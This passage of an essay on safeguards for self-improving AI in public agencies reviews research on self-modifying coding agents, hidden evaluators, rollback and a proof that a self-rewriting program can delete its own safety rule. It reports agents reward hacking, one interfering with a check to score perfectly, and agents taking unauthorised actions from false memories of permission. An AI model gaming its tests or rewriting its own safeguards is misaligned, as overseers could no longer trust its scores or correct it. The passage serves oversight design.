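June's program is worse by either standard, and the apparent improvement came entirely from a more lenient evaluator. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend comparing successive versions with one fixed evaluator under the same conditions. A fixed evaluator may miss new kinds of failure, so the agency would also need to add tests over time and score some old versions with both the old and new tests.

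An evaluator that never changes can still favour bad updates. Suppose the algorithm would take a harmful action in 10% of cases after one possible update and in 30% after another. Choosing between the updates at random would give an average of 20%. If the evaluator always picks the second because it lets the algorithm complete more tasks, the rate is 30%, ten percentage points higher than with random choice.

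A system that edits its own code may affect its test more directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites the code around a language model, such as its tools and working methods, but leaves the model itself unchanged. The Gödel machine, the theoretical program it is named after, changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers relied on tests. In each round, the software picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive. That version uses the logs of its past attempts to propose an improvement, then writes it into its code. The software runs the new version on a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

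After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included finer editing tools and a step that chose the best of several attempts at a task. The changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks with the evolved code and 19% with the original. In a separate experiment with a different goal, one version earned a perfect score by interfering with a check instead of solving the problem.

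Self-improving agents have become much better since then. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later systems that solved 56.7% and then 78.3% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench. These systems used different underlying models, so self-modification may not explain the whole rise. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

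The evaluator has also begun to change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an AI reviewer evolves together with the coding agent whose work it reviews. This may produce better reviewers, but an outsider who sees the scores rise would have to rescore old versions of the agent to tell whether the agent had improved or the reviewer's scoring had changed.

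### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The obvious safeguard is to let the system propose changes but keep the testing and approval beyond its control. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may suggest new skills but may not edit the security tests or extend its own permissions. Each change first runs in an isolated copy. An authority that the change cannot modify or replace then decides whether to adopt it. This independence matters most when the change affects the evaluator or the update procedure.

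The Darwin Gödel Machine had part of this separation, since it could not edit the process that kept the archive and chose which version to modify next. In the separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent because they had found that agents gamed the measure more often when they could see that code.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that separation works. The system it describes, AIDE², rewrites the code of an agent that carries out AI research tasks. The agent sees one set of scores as it works, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the agent's results also improve on hidden data. In eight days it kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On four outside benchmarks not used for selection, the final version matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two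 years. Reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that. The rate for the engineers' agent was 39%.

A rate of 32% is still far too high for a public authority. The result comes from one long run, and two further runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites. But the long run's result counts against the idea that self-modification always makes a system better at cheating.

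Hidden tests become less independent with use. The part of AIDE² that proposes rewrites could read the grades of earlier versions, so after 99 proposals those grades had influenced the design even though the test data stayed hidden. The outside benchmarks therefore matter as a separate check. An agency could do the same by having the regulator hold two sets of past cases, one for choosing updates and another that it uses only occasionally.

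A separate evaluator can still use a bad test. The benefits agency's 80–20 split, for instance, would still pass a test that counted only fraud cases. A separate AI evaluator may also share the system's blind spots, for example if both were trained on the same data.

### Tracing changes and undoing them

If a harmful change gets through, somebody has to find out what else it affected. Gong and colleagues recommend linking every accepted update to its source, its test results, whoever verified it, any new permissions, and everything the system later built on it. Without these links, deleting a bad update may leave its effects behind. For example, if developers trained a new model on the work of the coding agent that had stored its shortcut, the new model might learn the same shortcut.

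An agent's memories need the same records as its code. Gong and colleagues cite research in which false memories of having permission led agents to take unauthorised actions. For example, an agent that handles benefit claims might note that a supervisor allowed a claim without proof of income, but omit that the supervisor did so because of a flood. If the note identified the original case, an auditor could find the missing condition.

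The agency can then go back to an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found two ways for a program to stay in use after new tests had shown it was unsafe.

One reason limits set in advance can fail is that the software relies on old scores. Researchers ran 48 histories with existing self-improvement software and changed the permission rules partway through. When the software kept ranking programs by their earlier results, it retained an unsafe program in 22 histories, even though each of those archives contained a correct one. When the researchers ranked the same programs with up-to-date tests, the software always chose a program that was correct by those tests, but six of the 48 chosen programs proved unsafe in further tests that combined events in new ways.

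The other problem was a rule that kept the current program whenever every proposed replacement failed, even if the current program had failed too. Going back to the original program instead restored safety in all 14 cases where the researchers compared the two rules.

They recommend choosing an earlier version that passes today's tests, and pausing if none does. In their main study, programs under this rule ended up fully correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. When models tried to repair faulty code by continuing to edit it, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe after six rounds, compared with only one when they started again from the original.

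These were small, controlled tasks, and the conclusions assume that the tests were correct. But the results show a weakness in any emergency plan that simply returns an agency to the last approved version of its algorithm. If the benefit rules have changed since that approval, the old version may be wrong, and the agency should check for this before it needs to use that version.

Restoring an earlier version of an algorithm also does not reverse the decisions the later version made. Going back to an earlier risk model would not have helped the families whose allowances the Dutch tax authority stopped unless someone had also reopened their cases. An agency that records which version made each decision can at least find the people it needs to contact.

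### Can a safeguard inside the program hold?

Developers could instead write a safety rule into the system's own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that such a rule can never be completely secure if the system can rewrite that code.

Their proof concerns a program that contains a full description of itself. At each step, it reads its own source code, simulates itself for a limited time, evaluates the result and produces a successor. They prove that a finite series of these steps can lead to any program, with every version before the last still able to modify itself. At least one such series therefore removes the safety rule. Having the evaluator protect the rule doesn't help, because the evaluator's code is also part of the source and another series of steps can rewrite it.

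The proof makes the strong assumptions that the program can read and change every part of its source, that its evaluator accepts every change, and that the program tries possible versions in order until it reaches the target. A stricter evaluator would block many routes to the target for as long as it stayed in place. The proof therefore shows what is possible in principle, but not how likely it is. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say there is no established evidence that language models now in use can read and control their own weights in this way.

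I find the result less surprising than the mathematics makes it look, since a program that can overwrite any of its code can remove a prohibition written there. The practical conclusion is still sound. A rule that must hold however the program changes has to be enforceable from outside it, by separate software, hardware or an institution. The paper recommends regular outside audits and a human veto over changes, with the equipment that enforces them kept where the system cannot access it.

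A second theorem shows that the outside evaluator can have no general procedure that determines, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement. Tests can cover only what a version does in a limited time on particular cases. The officials in charge matter too, because one who approves every change is no stricter than the evaluator in the proof.

### Which systems these safeguards suit

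The safeguards work best for systems that change slowly enough to test and whose mistakes can later be discovered. A scoring model that staff retrain every month easily allows time for testing. The agency can store each version, test the next one on hidden cases and restore the previous one within a day. It may have to set up its own way of discovering mistakes, such as random inspections.

Coding agents that improve themselves in an isolated environment are also good candidates. They may try hundreds of bad versions without affecting anyone, and much of the testing is automatic. A public authority could use such an agent to develop its software, provided people and separate tests decide what it releases.

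Agents in the same office are harder to control if they share memories. The agency would have to save the memories along with the code, test the agents as a team and start fresh sessions often. If the agents run on a supplier's model, the agency's ability to roll back a change also depends on its contract with the supplier.

Each vendor can undo its own update, but only the hospital sees all four systems. The hospital could require every vendor to give notice of updates, and could run the new version of A alongside the old one for a few weeks without sending the new ratings to B or C. Staff would then see which patients the new version puts in a different category before any alarm threshold changes.

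A power grid leaves less time for any of this. Gong and colleagues warn that a controller tuned to ordinary demand may become worse at handling rare emergencies, and that restoring the old controller will not by itself stop a spreading blackout. Operators can test each version on the same simulated emergencies before using it. If the controller keeps changing while it runs, they also need fixed limits on what it can do to the grid and a simpler system ready to take over.

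A system that revises its own evaluator is the least suitable for public decisions. Researchers can study one safely in isolation, but an agency should not let it decide claims unless each new version first passes a separate, stable test and an accountable person approves it.
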